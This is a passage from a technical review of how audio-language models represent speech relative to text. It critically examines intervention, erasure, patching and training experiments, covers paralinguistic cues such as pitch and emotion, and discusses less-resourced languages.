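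Xiang and colleagues edited the speech vectors in four of their trained models while the models answered spoken general-knowledge questions from sd-qa, part of VoiceBench. They edited either all the speech positions that their Alignment Path Score matches to text tokens or only the three with the lowest similarity.

One edit, angle projection, gives the speech vector $s$ the direction of its text vector $t$. The other, length normalisation, keeps the direction and gives the speech vector the length of the text vector. In their simplest form, the edits are

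$$s_{\text{angle}} = \|s\|\,\frac{t}{\|t\|}, \qquad s_{\text{length}} = \|t\|\,\frac{s}{\|s\|}.$$

The table gives accuracy in percent. "Full" and "LoRA" are the two training methods, and the last row is a repeat on Qwen2-Audio.

| Model | Text | Speech | Angle, worst 3 | Angle, all | Length, worst 3 | Length, all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, full | 43.58 | 33.45 | 38.52 | 38.70 | 37.25 | 32.73 |
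| Qwen2.5-7B, LoRA | 47.92 | 38.88 | 40.51 | 38.88 | 38.16 | 31.10 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, full | 41.05 | 36.53 | 32.91 | 34.00 | 31.65 | 30.74 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, LoRA | 53.16 | 45.75 | 49.19 | 47.74 | 42.86 | 39.96 |
| Qwen2-Audio | 58.77 | 35.08 | 35.99 | 34.18 | 33.27 | 34.72 |

Rotating the three worst vectors raised accuracy from 45.75% to 49.19% in the Llama model trained with LoRA but lowered it from 36.53% to 32.91% in the fully fine-tuned one. Xiang and colleagues describe the gain as 7.52%, which is relative to the starting accuracy; the absolute gain is 3.4 percentage points. The percentages correspond to 553 questions, so the gain is 19 questions and the loss is 20. If the edit changed the outcome of a fifth of the questions, chance alone would typically shift the number of correct answers by about ten. Qwen2-Audio answered five more questions correctly after the edit.

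Rescaling lowered accuracy in nine of the ten cases. After rescaling, one model answered a question about the biggest wasp by describing the Great Barrier Reef. In the remaining case, rescaling raised the fully fine-tuned Qwen model's accuracy by 3.8 points, so a gain of this size doesn't require the directions to match.

Angle projection is also hard to interpret. Because each layer rescales its input, a speech vector with the direction of a text vector has almost the same effect on the next layer as that text vector. In effect, the edit inserts three tokens of the written question into the spoken one, and the worst-matched tokens are probably often the ones the model misrecognized. For example, one model talked about the languages of Britain when asked what people speak in Brittany. After the edit, it correctly answered Breton.

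The gains therefore suggest that a model can use a few text vectors in the middle of a spoken question, but they do not show that it uses the resemblance its own speech states had to text before the edit. Xiang and colleagues don't specify which layer they edited, and they did not test turning the vectors towards the wrong words or editing random positions. If the model processes these positions as text, replacing "Brittany" with "Normandy" should change its answer accordingly.

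Hsu and colleagues tried a cruder way of making speech look like text, shifting and scaling Qwen2.5-Omni's speech states to match the means and standard deviations of text states. At the input layer, this reduced accuracy on BBH from 62.3% to 46.8%, slightly below guessing. At the last layer, where little computation remains, accuracy was 61.2%. The early layers evidently depend on speech having its own statistics. They did not report the same test in the middle layers, where speech and text are most similar.

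### Erasing the directions that predict text

If a model relies on text-like information, removing that information should harm its answers. Billa tested this in Ultravox and Qwen2-Audio with LEACE (least-squares concept erasure). A linear predictor can find a concept $z$ in a state $x$ only if the two covary, so LEACE makes the smallest change that brings their covariance to zero:

$$x' = x - P(x-\mu), \qquad \mathrm{Cov}(x',z)=0.$$

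Here $\mu$ is the average state and the matrix $P$ picks out the part of $x$ that carries the concept. If a single coordinate distinguished recordings that begin with "the" from all others, LEACE would set that coordinate to its average in every state.

Billa applied the erasure at nine layers at once, from layer 0 to layer 31, so that the model could not recover the information from a nearby untouched layer. The "text" condition erased the directions that predict an utterance's first word. Another condition erased character sequences, as found by the spelling probe, and a third erased character frequencies. The controls erased either pitch and energy or 159 random directions. The table gives accuracy in percent on news topics (AG News), positive or negative film reviews (SST-2) and commonsense questions (CSQA).

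| Erased | Directions | Ultravox: AG News / SST-2 / CSQA | Qwen2-Audio: AG News / SST-2 / CSQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 82.9 / 86.1 / 70.4 | 80.6 / 83.0 / 63.6 |
| First word | 159 | 0.0 / 0.0 / 0.1 | 0.0 / 0.0 / 0.0 |
| Character sequence | 49 | 9.0 / 63.8 / 44.9 | 0.0 / 0.0 / 0.0 |
| Character frequencies | 48 | 5.9 / 19.4 / 19.6 | 20.1 / 35.5 / 6.5 |
| Pitch and energy | 2 | 70.0 / 70.4 / 50.8 | 75.1 / 79.1 / 57.1 |
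| Random | 159 | 78.9 / 84.6 / 58.6 | 74.0 / 79.5 / 51.0 |
| Guessing | – | 25 / 50 / 20 | 25 / 50 / 20 |

Billa concludes that text-predictive directions are causally necessary for the tasks. This must be true in a broad sense, because accuracy falls to zero. But a model that had lost only the content of the recording could still guess and would score about 50% on film reviews, so a score of zero means that the tested model no longer produced valid answers.

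The likely reason is that the erasure also applied while the model was writing its reply. A language model needs text-predictive directions to produce written words, whatever form its input takes. Billa also left out $\mu$, the average audio state, because it was so unsuitable for written tokens that adding it made the model collapse. Without $\mu$, the edit removes whatever all states share along the erased directions, as well as the differences between words.

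The random control doesn't correct for this. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, 159 random directions account for about 4% of a vector's squared length on average, whereas directions fitted to the data can account for far more. The number of directions erased appears to be a poor guide to the size of the disruption. Erasing only the two directions for pitch and energy lowered Ultravox's score on news topics by 12.9 points, compared with 4.0 points for erasing all 159 random directions.

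When Billa erased character sequences in Ultravox, accuracy fell to 9% on news topics but stayed at 45% on commonsense questions. This pattern also seems inconsistent with the loss of a transcript, which would probably hurt accuracy on news topics less, since a few keywords can be enough to identify a topic.

Consistent with the earlier probes, erasing character sequences does more damage in Qwen2-Audio, where the spelling probe works from the first layer, than in Ultravox, where the probe barely works. As Billa notes, LEACE can't remove information that the probe fails to find. It also leaves nonlinear information in place, which linear probes can't detect either.

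A cleaner experiment would erase these directions only at speech positions, not in the prompt or the reply. If the model uses the erased information, its accuracy on spoken questions should fall to the guessing rate, while its accuracy on the same questions in writing should stay the same.

### The same mistakes as a cascade

Billa also compared each audio model with a cascade built from Whisper and what Billa took to be the same language model. If an audio model relies on something like a transcript, the two systems should agree on individual questions. Cohen's kappa measures this agreement after correcting for chance:

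$$\kappa = \frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the observed share of identical answers and $p_e$ the share expected by chance. Ultravox reached a kappa of 0.93 on news topics, 0.78 on commonsense questions and 0.75 on film reviews. With four equally common topics, 0.93 means identical answers to about 95% of questions. Two cascades with different Whisper models but the same language model agreed with each other at 0.93 to 0.98.

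Much of the agreement comes from the language model. On commonsense questions, Ultravox's agreement with the cascade rose from a kappa of 0.65 to 0.78 when Billa replaced a cascade built on Qwen2.5 with one built on Llama 3.1, the model inside Ultravox. Using a cascade with a different language model would have understated how similar Ultravox is to a cascade.

When Ultravox and its cascade both misclassified a news story, they chose the same wrong topic 96% of the time. Random choice among the three wrong topics would give 33%, but this baseline is too low because some topics are easier to confuse than others. For instance, both systems labelled stories about technology companies as business news. In 81% of the shared errors, the transcript was correct, so the mistake arose in classifying the story.

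Such agreement shows that Ultravox extracts much the same content from speech as a transcript provides, and makes similar judgements about it. It is only weak evidence that the middle layers hold that content, or hold it in the form of text, because a model with an entirely separate code for speech could produce the same agreement if its later layers turned that code into the same judgements.

### Copying states from one run to another

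Activation patching is a more precise intervention. Researchers run a model on a good input and a damaged one, then copy some hidden states from the good run into the damaged run. If the model then gives the right answer, the copied states contain enough information to produce it.

Fan and colleagues did this in Qwen3-Omni with ten clips that the model answered correctly from the audio but incorrectly once they had set the audio features to zero. They copied the states at the audio positions in one band of layers at a time. The share of the lost preference for the right answer that returned is

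$$R = \frac{g_{\text{patched}}-g_{\text{damaged}}}{g_{\text{clean}}-g_{\text{damaged}}},$$

with $g$ the gap in score between the right answer and its competitor.

| Layers copied | Answers restored | Preference recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Early, before 17 | 10 of 10 | 95.7% |
| Middle, 17 to 38 | 9 of 10 | 89.1% |
| Late, after 38 | 0 of 10 | 4.8% |

The early result is expected, because all later layers then work from the clean audio states. The middle result is more useful because it shows that states at the audio positions still affect the answer more than a third of the way through the network. By the late layers, the positions that produce the answer apparently already contain the necessary information, so restoring the audio positions no longer recovers the answer. The test used only ten clips, but the difference between nine restored answers and none is too large to be chance.

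At least in this model, these results conflict with the most natural interpretation of the logit lens, that content matters most in the layers where it is easiest to read. In Fan and colleagues' readout, answers at the audio positions separated real from mismatched clips most clearly in the late layers, but restoring the late-layer states at those positions had almost no effect on the model's answer.

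However, patching doesn't isolate the middle audio states as the source of the answer, because copying the middle states at the text positions also restored nine of ten answers. Those positions had already attended to the clean audio. Patching also doesn't test whether the text-like part of an audio state is the part that matters. Fan and colleagues copied whole vectors from one audio run to another, including pitch, background noise and any words, and most of their clips are not mainly speech.

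Fan and colleagues also removed one layer at a time, passing its input unchanged to the next layer. Without the first layer, accuracy over 40 clips fell by 65 percentage points. Removing any single layer between the first and the last lowered accuracy by at most ten points, or four clips. A shared state could still be essential, because neighbouring layers may supply similar updates.

Researchers can test sharing directly by identifying a mechanism with one kind of input and manipulating it with the other. *Generation-Step-Aware Framework for Cross-Modal Representation and Control in Multilingual Speech-Text Models* (2026) does this for neurons that control the output language in multilingual models. Manipulating neurons identified from speech also changed the output language when the model generated from text, so speech and text share part of the mechanism that controls it. But a model could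 share this mechanism even if it processed the two inputs quite differently, because choosing a language is part of producing the output. In the same study, the alignment of language representations on the input side varied greatly between models.

### Similar middle layers, different answers

Hsu and colleagues asked whether speech and text lead to the same answer once their middle layers resemble each other. They applied the logit lens at the last position before the reply and computed the margin

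$$m_\ell = q_\ell(\text{right}) - \max_{c\,\neq\,\text{right}} q_\ell(c),$$

where $q_\ell$ gives the probabilities of the possible answers, scaled to add up to 1. The questions came from BBH, with two possible answers each, and the model was Qwen2.5-Omni, which has a clear band of high CKA in its middle layers.

On questions that the model got right in only one version, the margin in layers 23 to 28 was larger in that version, by 0.135 when it was text and 0.230 when it was speech. With two answers, these differences amount to 7 and 12 percentage points in the probability of the right answer.

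The sorting makes this result almost inevitable, even though the sorting and the margins came from separate runs with different prompts. The result only confirms that the preference in the late layers is associated with the model's final answer. When Hsu and colleagues used probabilities over the whole vocabulary, the differences shrank to 0.057 and 0.053, and the contrast between the two groups disappeared for the web-of-lies questions.

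Questions that a model answers correctly in both speech and text give a fairer comparison, because the sorting does not favour either version. On these questions, MiniCPM-o's average late margin, measured in raw scores, was 3.67 for speech and 6.17 for text on SpeechMMLU, and 2.07 for speech and 3.82 for text on BBH. Speech therefore produced a weaker preference even when the model answered correctly. The sorting is imperfect because the scoring program could not read between 17% and 33% of MiniCPM-o's answers and counted them as wrong.

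Hsu and colleagues correctly conclude that geometric alignment does not imply functional equivalence. Suppose the text state is (10, 1), the speech state is (10, −1), and a later layer outputs "yes" if the second number is positive and "no" otherwise. The two states have a cosine similarity of 0.98, but the layer outputs "yes" for text and "no" for speech, even though it uses the same coordinate in both cases. Different answers therefore do not show that the model does not use the shared representation, because they may result from the small part in which the two states differ.

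### Sharpening attention without improving answers

To test whether the late layers depend on how they draw on speech, Hsu and colleagues edited Qwen2.5-Omni's attention. At the last prompt position, they took each head's attention weights $p_j$ over the speech and replaced them with

$$p'_j = \frac{p_j^{1/\tau}}{\sum_k p_k^{1/\tau}}, \qquad \tau = 0.6.$$

This sharpens the distribution. For example, weights of 0.6 and 0.4 on two positions would become 0.66 and 0.34. The input, the number of positions and the total attention on speech stayed the same.

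The model had to reply X or Y, each standing for one of the two answers. Hsu and colleagues tested the same 1,000 BBH questions in four conditions by swapping the letters and changing the order of the instructions. The table gives the range of changes in the score gap between X and Y, regardless of which letter was correct.

| Edit | Layers | Change in the gap across conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Sharpen attention to speech | 23–28 | +0.008 to +0.033 |
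| Sharpen attention to speech | 12–17 | −0.004 to +0.006 |
| Shuffle the sharpened weights | 23–28 | −0.034 to +0.005 |
| Flatten attention to text | 23–28 | −0.030 to −0.005 |

Late sharpening increased the gap in all four conditions, and the confidence intervals excluded zero. The middle-layer control had an interval entirely above zero in only one condition, and the shuffled control had none. The way late layers distribute their attention over speech therefore affects how strongly the model prefers one letter, but the effect is tiny. A change of 0.033 alters the odds between the two letters by about 3%.

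A stronger preference can be for the wrong answer. Hsu and colleagues had decided in advance to count a change as an improvement only if the model chose the same answer at least 75% of the time when they swapped the answers' letters. With speech, it did so 74% of the time with one order of instructions and 60% with the other. Much of its preference was for a particular letter, regardless of which answer it labeled. The experiment therefore can't show that sharper attention would repair spoken answers.

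A second attention experiment came closer to testing whether speech could benefit from text processing. Hsu and colleagues took the query, the vector that determines what a position attends to, from the written run and used it to compute attention weights over the speech. They then mixed these weights into the original ones at 25%. If speech and text were fully interchangeable, this should bring the model's next-token predictions from speech closer to those from text. The average change was indistinguishable from zero, and a query from the wrong question did not do significantly worse. This null result is hard to interpret because the edit was mild and confined to the last six layers, but it does not support the idea that the model merely attends to the wrong parts of a speech representation that is otherwise like text.

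### Training for similarity at different depths

If similarity in the middle layers helps a model answer, training for it should improve the answers more than training for similarity elsewhere. Ye and colleagues tested this with Qwen3-4B frozen and speech at 4.17 positions per second. At one chosen layer, they averaged the speech states and the text states of each utterance and scaled the averages to length 1. For a batch of $B$ recordings and transcripts, they then added the contrastive loss

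$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{align}} = -\sum_{i=1}^{B}\log\frac{\exp(\hat h_{s,i}^\top \hat h_{t,i}/0.07)}{\sum_{j=1}^{B}\exp(\hat h_{s,i}^\top \hat h_{t,j}/0.07)}.$$

The loss is low only if a recording is more similar to its own transcript than to the others in the batch. A component shared by all states does not lower the loss, so the loss measures the kind of similarity meant by convergence. Raising a transcript's cosine similarity by 0.1 increases its weight in the sum about fourfold.

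| Layer with the loss | Accuracy on Llama Questions | Change in points |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.3 | – |
| Embedding (input) | 21.7 | −1.6 |
| A quarter of the way | 25.0 | +1.7 |
| Halfway | 30.7 | +7.4 |
| Three quarters | 27.7 | +4.4 |

Training for similarity between speech and text representations worked better halfway through the language model than at its input, which is some of the best evidence that convergence in the middle layers is useful. The language model was frozen, so training could only change the speech vectors entering it. Matching the input vectors probably helps less because their average doesn't reflect word order or context.

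The exact ranking of the layers is less certain. The margin of error is about seven points, and each setting has only one training run. Applying the loss halfway through the model beats using no loss by barely more than this margin, and its three-point lead over applying the loss three quarters of the way through could easily be chance. Ye and colleagues also applied the loss throughout training, including when the model learned to produce speech. The model had to answer in speech, so some of the gain may come from better spoken output.

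Wang and colleagues reward similarity while a model reasons. Their method, TARS (Trajectory Alignment for Reasoning in Speech), uses reinforcement learning, in which the model generates answers and training makes those with higher rewards more likely. For each question, it generates four answers from speech and four from text. A spoken question's answer receives

$$R = R_{\text{base}} + R_{\text{rep}} + R_{\text{beh}}.$$

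The base reward is for a correct answer in the right format. $R_{\text{rep}}$ is the cosine similarity between averaged hidden states from the spoken and written runs, averaged over all layers. $R_{\text{beh}}$ uses a separate embedding model to measure whether the two written replies have similar meanings. Answers to written questions receive only the base reward. TARS compares each answer's reward only with those of other answers to the same kind of input, since answers to spoken questions would otherwise nearly always look worse than average.

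The table gives speech accuracy, averaged over two multiple-choice benchmarks. The first row has the models reason step by step without further training.

| Training | Phi-4-Multimodal | Qwen2.5-Omni |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 70.06 | 74.50 |
| Base reward, written questions only | 76.86 | not reported |
| Base reward, speech and text | 73.17 | 77.10 |
| Plus similar hidden states | 75.83 | 76.45 |
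| Plus similar replies | 78.73 | 77.71 |
| Plus both | 79.57 | 76.84 |

The hidden-state reward raised Phi-4-Multimodal's score by 2.7 points and lowered Qwen2.5-Omni's by 0.7. Wang and colleagues suggest that the Qwen model was already highly trained and works better when it can process speech differently. But sampling error alone is about 0.9 points, so the loss is too small to support much explanation. In both models, rewarding similar replies worked better than rewarding similar states.

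When Wang and colleagues rewarded similarity in only one group of Phi-4-Multimodal's 32 layers, layers 11 to 20 gave the best result, 75.48%, almost as good as using all layers. This resembles Ye and colleagues' halfway result, but the reward compares states at the reply tokens, so it doesn't necessarily make the speech states more like the transcript's. The reward also includes no comparison with mismatched questions, so it could increase because the states for all replies share a larger common component.

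The result from training on written questions alone may be more revealing. This training gave Phi-4-Multimodal 76.86% on speech, more than combined training with the hidden-state reward. The improvement on text carried over to speech even though no training example contained speech, so the two inputs must share some of the computation behind the answers. What they share might be the reasoning itself, or only better habits in writing out and formatting a reply.

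TARS also narrowed the accuracy gap between speech and text, from 15.2 points to 4.0 in Phi-4-Multimodal and from 4.9 to 1.7 in Qwen2.5-Omni. Wang and colleagues report that Phi-4-Multimodal recovered 100.45% of its text performance, but they divide by the original model's text accuracy, and the trained model is still more accurate on text than on speech. Its transcription error rate hardly changed, which suggests that the gains came from how the model uses speech rather than from recognizing the words more accurately.

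### What "shared" can mean

The interventions show that similar states, common processing and equal answers don't always occur together, though researchers sometimes use "shared" as if they did. Text-only training improves speech answers, so some of the processing must be common. Yet speech produces weaker preferences than text in MiniCPM-o, even on questions the model answers correctly in both modalities. A model can pass speech and text through the same layers, have those layers read much the same directions, and still lose accuracy on speech because the speech states are noisier or slightly displaced.

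The modality gap is a poor test of whether a model uses a shared representation, because a model with a large gap may still use one, and a small gap could arise from separate routes that both work well. A better test is to measure how much of the answer depends on the part of a speech state that matches text, and to check whether changing that part has the same effect for speech and text inputs.

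None of these experiments measures that directly. A direct test could start with the spoken question "What is the capital of France?" and the difference between the text states for "France" and "Italy" in a middle layer. Adding that difference to the speech states for "France" should change the answer from Paris to Rome if the model uses the same code for both inputs. Differences of the same size between unrelated words would serve as a control, and repeating the edit at every layer would show where the model uses the code. If the edit changed the answer in half as many spoken questions as written ones, the model would be using a shared code for speech, but less reliably than for text.

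## Voice, emotion and less-resourced languages

A transcript leaves out the speaker's age, mood and tone of voice. If a language model turned speech states into copies of text states, it would lose this information in its middle layers. But a hidden state has thousands of dimensions, so the model could instead add a text-like component and keep the information about the speaker.

Similarity scores cannot easily tell these cases apart. Suppose a speech state is $h = w + v$, where $w$ is the text state for the same word and $v$ is a voice component at right angles to it. Then

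$$\cos(h,w)=\frac{\|w\|}{\sqrt{\|w\|^2+\|v\|^2}}.$$

The cosine is 0.71 if the word and voice components are equally long and 0.45 if the voice component is twice as long. A linear probe could recover both the word and the voice in either case. Modest similarity between speech and text is therefore compatible with a model that keeps both, although noise would also lower the cosine.

### Pitch and energy

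Billa trained linear probes to predict energy (roughly, loudness) and pitch from hidden states. The table gives the share of variance they explained.

| Layer | Energy, Qwen2-Audio | Energy, Ultravox | Energy, Whisper | Pitch, Qwen2-Audio | Pitch, Ultravox | Pitch, Whisper |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.92 | 0.86 | 0.99 | 0.63 | 0.37 | 0.71 |
| 8 | 0.92 | 0.86 | 0.98 | 0.61 | 0.35 | 0.78 |
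| 16 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.98 | 0.57 | 0.36 | 0.76 |
| 24 | 0.87 | 0.83 | 0.97 | 0.49 | 0.34 | 0.73 |
| 31 | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.96 | 0.48 | 0.31 | 0.67 |

At layer 24 of Qwen2-Audio, the probe still explains 87% of the variance in energy, although words from the transcript are starting to appear in the logit lens. A layer's states can evidently contain both acoustic and text-like content.

Pitch information fades more, and Billa concludes that the models lose finer acoustic detail as they form text. The timing in Qwen2-Audio is consistent with this, since the largest drop comes between layers 16 and 24, just as words start to become readable with the logit lens. Ultravox fits this explanation less well, because more words are readable than in Qwen2-Audio but the pitch score falls by only 0.06. Ultravox also behaves more like a cascade, so a model can work much as if it had a transcript while keeping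 most of its initial pitch information.

However, the directions that encode words and voice may partly overlap. When Billa erased the directions for pitch and energy in Qwen2-Audio, the spelling probe's score fell by up to 0.25, while in Ultravox it changed by less than 0.03. Part of the overlap in Qwen2-Audio could come from pauses, since low energy also indicates that there is no letter to spell.

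### Layers for voice and layers for meaning

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Resurfacing Paralinguistic Awareness in Large Audio Language Models*, studied paralinguistic cues, the information in speech beyond its words. They tested Qwen2.5-Omni and Kimi-Audio, each with 28 layers numbered 0 to 27. They used probes to identify the speaker's age group, gender or emotion from averaged speech states. The speech was synthetic, and its wording gave no clue to the answer.

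In both models, the probes did well in layers 0 to 6. Their accuracy dropped at layer 7 and kept falling until it was close to chance. A probe for the intent of spoken commands, such as switching a bathroom light on or off, did poorly up to layer 6, improved sharply at layer 7 and declined from layer 15. Yang and colleagues therefore assign voice to layers 0 to 6 and meaning to layers 7 to 14.

This is the best evidence that models discard the voice as they extract meaning, but in *Heard but Not Heeded*, Koduru, Singh and colleagues (2026) found that probes could still identify speaking style at the last layer of one of the same models. They used recordings of the same sentences in seven styles, including happy, sad and whispered, and tested each probe on a speaker not used in its training. Guessing would give 14% accuracy. In Qwen2.5-Omni, accuracy fell only from about 81% just after the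 adapter to 74% at the last layer, and in Qwen2-Audio it stayed between 78% and 80% throughout the language model.

Both teams averaged the states over time and used linear probes, so the disagreement probably comes from the data. Speaking style is a different cue from age or gender, and whispering and laughter are acoustically extreme. Yang and colleagues also had only 100 recordings per category, which would make it hard to find cues that become weaker relative to the rest of the state.

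### Training selected layers

A training experiment by Yang and colleagues suggests that their probes missed information. They trained the models to adapt their replies to the speaker. For instance, if a child asks how to fix a broken lamp, the model should tell the child to get help from an adult. GPT-4.1 scored each reply 1 if it suited the speaker, 0 if it was general and −1 if it suited the wrong kind of speaker. The table gives the average score after training different layers with LoRA.

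| Layers trained | Qwen2.5-Omni: age / gender / emotion | Kimi-Audio: age / gender / emotion |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.01 / 0.10 / 0.02 | −0.01 / 0.09 / 0.02 |
| 0–6 | 0.93 / 0.95 / 0.35 | 0.92 / 0.88 / 0.46 |
| 7–14 | 0.93 / 0.93 / 0.37 | 0.70 / 0.71 / 0.31 |
| 0–14 | 0.96 / 0.95 / 0.46 | 0.92 / 0.97 / 0.62 |
| 15–27 | 0.75 / 0.75 / 0.02 | 0.03 / 0.02 / 0.02 |
| 20–27 | 0.58 / 0.59 / −0.08 | −0.04 / −0.05 / −0.24 |
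| All | 0.92 / 0.96 / 0.39 | 0.89 / 0.95 / 0.62 |

When only layers 20 to 27 are trained, their input still comes from frozen earlier layers. Qwen2.5-Omni reaches 0.58 for age and 0.59 for gender under this training, so its states must carry both cues more than two thirds of the way through the network. The same training doesn't work in Kimi-Audio, whose earlier layers have either removed the cues or left them in a form that the later layers can't easily learn to use. Emotion, which had six categories, is hard to recover in the late layers of both models.

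Training layers 0 to 14 worked about as well as training all of them, or slightly better. The full method also trained small classifiers on the layer-14 states to predict the speaker's attributes. These classifiers mostly helped with emotion in Qwen2.5-Omni. On 70 requests in children's voices, the share of replies suited to a child rose from 7% to 97% in Qwen2.5-Omni and from 4% to 99% in Kimi-Audio.

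The requests were new to the models, but the children's voices came from the same set of 11 synthetic speakers used in training. Results for new voices are available only for gender, where the share of suitable replies fell from 96.5% to 92% in Qwen2.5-Omni and to 68.5% in Kimi-Audio.

### When a cue becomes a word

*AudioLens* places attributes such as emotion much later in the network. It applied the logit lens to the last position of prompts such as "The speaker's emotion is", using 500 recordings per attribute. For each layer, the score $I_\ell$ is the share of recordings for which the correct label has a higher probability than the other labels. The "critical layer" is a weighted average of layer numbers:

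$$\ell^*=\frac{\sum_\ell s_\ell\,\ell}{\sum_\ell s_\ell},\qquad s_\ell=\max\!\left(0,\; I_\ell-\frac{1.2}{|Y|}\right),$$

where $|Y|$ is the number of possible labels. Only layers that beat guessing by at least a fifth count. The table gives the critical layer, followed by accuracy in percent. DeSTA2 is an audio model that also receives a transcript.

| Model | Gender | Spoken language | Emotion |
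|---|---|---|---|
| DeSTA2 | 23.9 / 85.0 | 26.2 / 91.5 | 28.8 / 33.5 |
| Qwen-Audio | 25.6 / 67.5 | 28.0 / 88.7 | 30.9 / 43.2 |
| Qwen2-Audio | 24.4 / 86.2 | 28.6 / 90.5 | 29.9 / 64.4 |

In all three models, gender becomes readable first and emotion last. Yang and colleagues found voice cues in the first layers, but they probed the speech states, while *AudioLens* examined the end of the prompt, where the model is about to name the attribute. Both results can hold, because a cue can be present in the speech states from the first layers and become a word at the end of the prompt only in the late layers. When *AudioLens* prevented the last position from attending to the audio, accuracy usually fell, so the model takes much of the cue directly from the speech states.

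*AudioLens* also reports that, for wrong answers, the correct label becomes more readable partway through the network and then fades. This follows partly from how the recordings were sorted. An answer counts as wrong when the correct label doesn't come first at the last layer, so the curve for wrong answers has to end at zero.

### Present in the states, missing from the answer

Peng and Nuchged (2026), in *Represented but Ignored*, compared recordings with the same or nearly the same words but different intonation or emotion. They tested four audio language models, for a total of 11 combinations of model and contrast. In eight combinations, the logit lens separated the categories well in the late layers, with an AUC of 0.81 to 1.00. AUC is the probability that a recording from the category scores higher than one from outside it, so guessing gives 0.5.

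In seven of the 11 combinations, the models had a readable cue but used it less than when the cue was written out in a transcript. This is a demanding comparison, since the written cue nearly gives away the answer. Peng and Nuchged also added the average direction for a category to the late states. This moved answers towards that category in general, which shows that the models can act on such a direction, but it did not selectively correct the wrong answers.

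Phi-4-Multimodal is an exception because it loses much of the emotional information before the language model receives it. On one set of emotional recordings, probes of its encoder never exceeded 52% accuracy, compared with about 72% for the other models.

A model's states can preserve a vocal cue that does not influence its answer. Koduru and colleagues asked models to describe the tone of each recording and sorted the descriptions into the seven styles. Qwen2-Audio, whose states preserved style best within the language model, was right 20% of the time, compared with 54% for Qwen2.5-Omni. Qwen2-Audio recognised 1% of whispered recordings, while Qwen2.5-Omni recognised 94%. Qwen2-Audio described the tone of "Go to hell!" as angry or disgusted in six of the seven styles, apparently basing its description on the words.

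Koduru and colleagues attribute Qwen2.5-Omni's advantage to its training to produce speech. The two models also differ in their language model, adapter and training data, so the comparison can't show that speech training is the cause. Giving a free description is also harder than choosing among seven labels, as the probe does. All three models tested scored below 6% on "confused", perhaps because they rarely use words that count as that style.

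Billa's erasure experiment suggests that Ultravox makes little use of pitch and energy. Erasing the directions for pitch and energy lowered its accuracy at recognising emotions in dialogue from the television series *Friends* only from 40.8% to 37.7%. Qwen2-Audio's accuracy fell from 43.5% to 25.5%, but erasing random directions lowered it further, to 19.1%, so the drop is weak evidence about whether the model uses the voice.

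In most of the models tested, convergence adds a representation of the words without replacing information about the voice. Some acoustic detail weakens in deeper layers, and Kimi-Audio may lose more, but the more common problem is that the model's answer depends mainly on the words.

### Where the recording beats the text

Models do use the voice on some tasks. On IEMOCAP, a collection of acted conversations, Mousavi and colleagues found that Audio Flamingo 3 recognised 73% of emotions from the recording and 44% from the transcript. Qwen2-Audio, Qwen2.5-Omni and SALMONN scored 13 to 15 points higher with the recording than with the transcript. Some of Audio Flamingo 3's larger gain may come from its training data, which include widely used emotion collections, according to Peng and Nuchged.

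The best ALAS scores on the same recordings ranged from 0.99 to 1.10, close to the nominal no-information level of 1. For three of the four models, they were worse than on MMAU. Weak word matching can occur alongside better accuracy from audio because ALAS measures only the match to words, not tone.

Mousavi and colleagues attribute the weak match to the task, because recognising an emotion requires little matching of individual words. The recordings may matter more than the task, because the audio states can't depend on the instruction if the audio comes first in the input. Uninformative states also score lower on longer transcripts, so equal scores on different datasets need not mean equally good matches.

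A larger reversal appears on MMSU, a benchmark that includes questions about stress, intonation, pauses and emotion. On its 2,420 reasoning questions, Hsu and colleagues found that speech beat text-only prompting by 34.3 points in Qwen2.5-Omni and 26.9 points in MiniCPM-o. Answer formatting explains part of the difference in Qwen2.5-Omni. The scoring program could not read 257 of that model's answers to text, compared with one answer to speech, and counted them as wrong. Even if all 257 had been correct, speech would lead by about 24 points. MiniCPM-o had only four unreadable answers to text, so formatting explains almost none of its difference.

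Tone of voice probably doesn't explain all the rest, because the gaps are also large on tasks that depend mostly on wording. In Qwen2.5-Omni, speech leads text by 55 points on words with several meanings and by 36 on translation. When choosing how a passage continues, both models score 22.7% from text, about what guessing among four options would give. That would make sense if the text-only prompt lacked the words of the recording as well as its sound. In that case, the reversal would mainly measure how much it helps to have the recording at all.

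Fan and colleagues gave Qwen3-Omni either a clip or the model's own written caption of it, which left out emotion by design. On 1,000 clips from MMAU, accuracy was 7.6 points higher with the audio. Among clips where the two runs disagreed, the speaker's role was readable in the middle layers for 24 of 27 with audio and 19 of 27 with the caption. Of the 39 emotional states readable from audio, 33 were missing with the caption. Much of this last difference is unsurprising because the captions excluded emotion, and a caption can also omit words spoken in the clip.

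### Less-resourced languages

Most of these experiments used English. Across the 30 languages that Lee and colleagues studied, speech and text representations were consistently less similar for languages with less training data.

The text representations may be partly responsible. SALMONN's language model, Vicuna, has a vocabulary of only 32,000 tokens, so it splits many scripts into single characters or bytes. In a middle layer, written Khmer, Armenian and Japanese still form separate clusters. If the model represents a written sentence poorly, even a good representation of the speech won't match it well. The encoder may also represent speech in these languages poorly, and the similarity scores can't separate the two causes.

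Lee and colleagues also conclude that the gap between speech and text is larger than the gap between languages. In SeamlessM4T and SALMONN, a written sentence was nearly always more similar to its written translation in at least one other language than to its own recording. However, they compared the recording with the most similar of 29 translations. A closely related language will often provide a very similar sentence, so the result doesn't mean that a typical translation is closer than the recording. SONAR, which is explicitly trained to bring speech and text together, mostly showed the opposite pattern.

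Representations of translated sentences were also less similar in speech than in text, except in SALMONN's first layers. In the middle layers of SeamlessM4T and SONAR, written sentences group by meaning, while spoken ones group by language or language family. Lee and colleagues suggest that varied voices, speaking rates and recording conditions make speech harder to represent by meaning alone. Speech representations would then carry both a sentence's meaning and the sound of its language.

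### Several languages in the middle layers

The words read from speech states can be in a different language from the recording. In Qwen3-Omni, Fan and colleagues found many Chinese words for English clips, and the same idea often appeared in several languages. For one music clip, the middle layers showed the word for music in English, Chinese, Spanish, German and Italian. On other clips, "president" also appeared in Chinese and Korean, and "water" in Spanish and French.

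Chinese words for "bird" tracked the audio, as the Chinese word for music did, and were 9 to 20 times as common for birdsong as for other clips. Fan and colleagues conclude that the model holds a concept independent of any one language. The result could also arise because translations have similar output vectors, so a state close to the English word's vector would give its translations high scores too.

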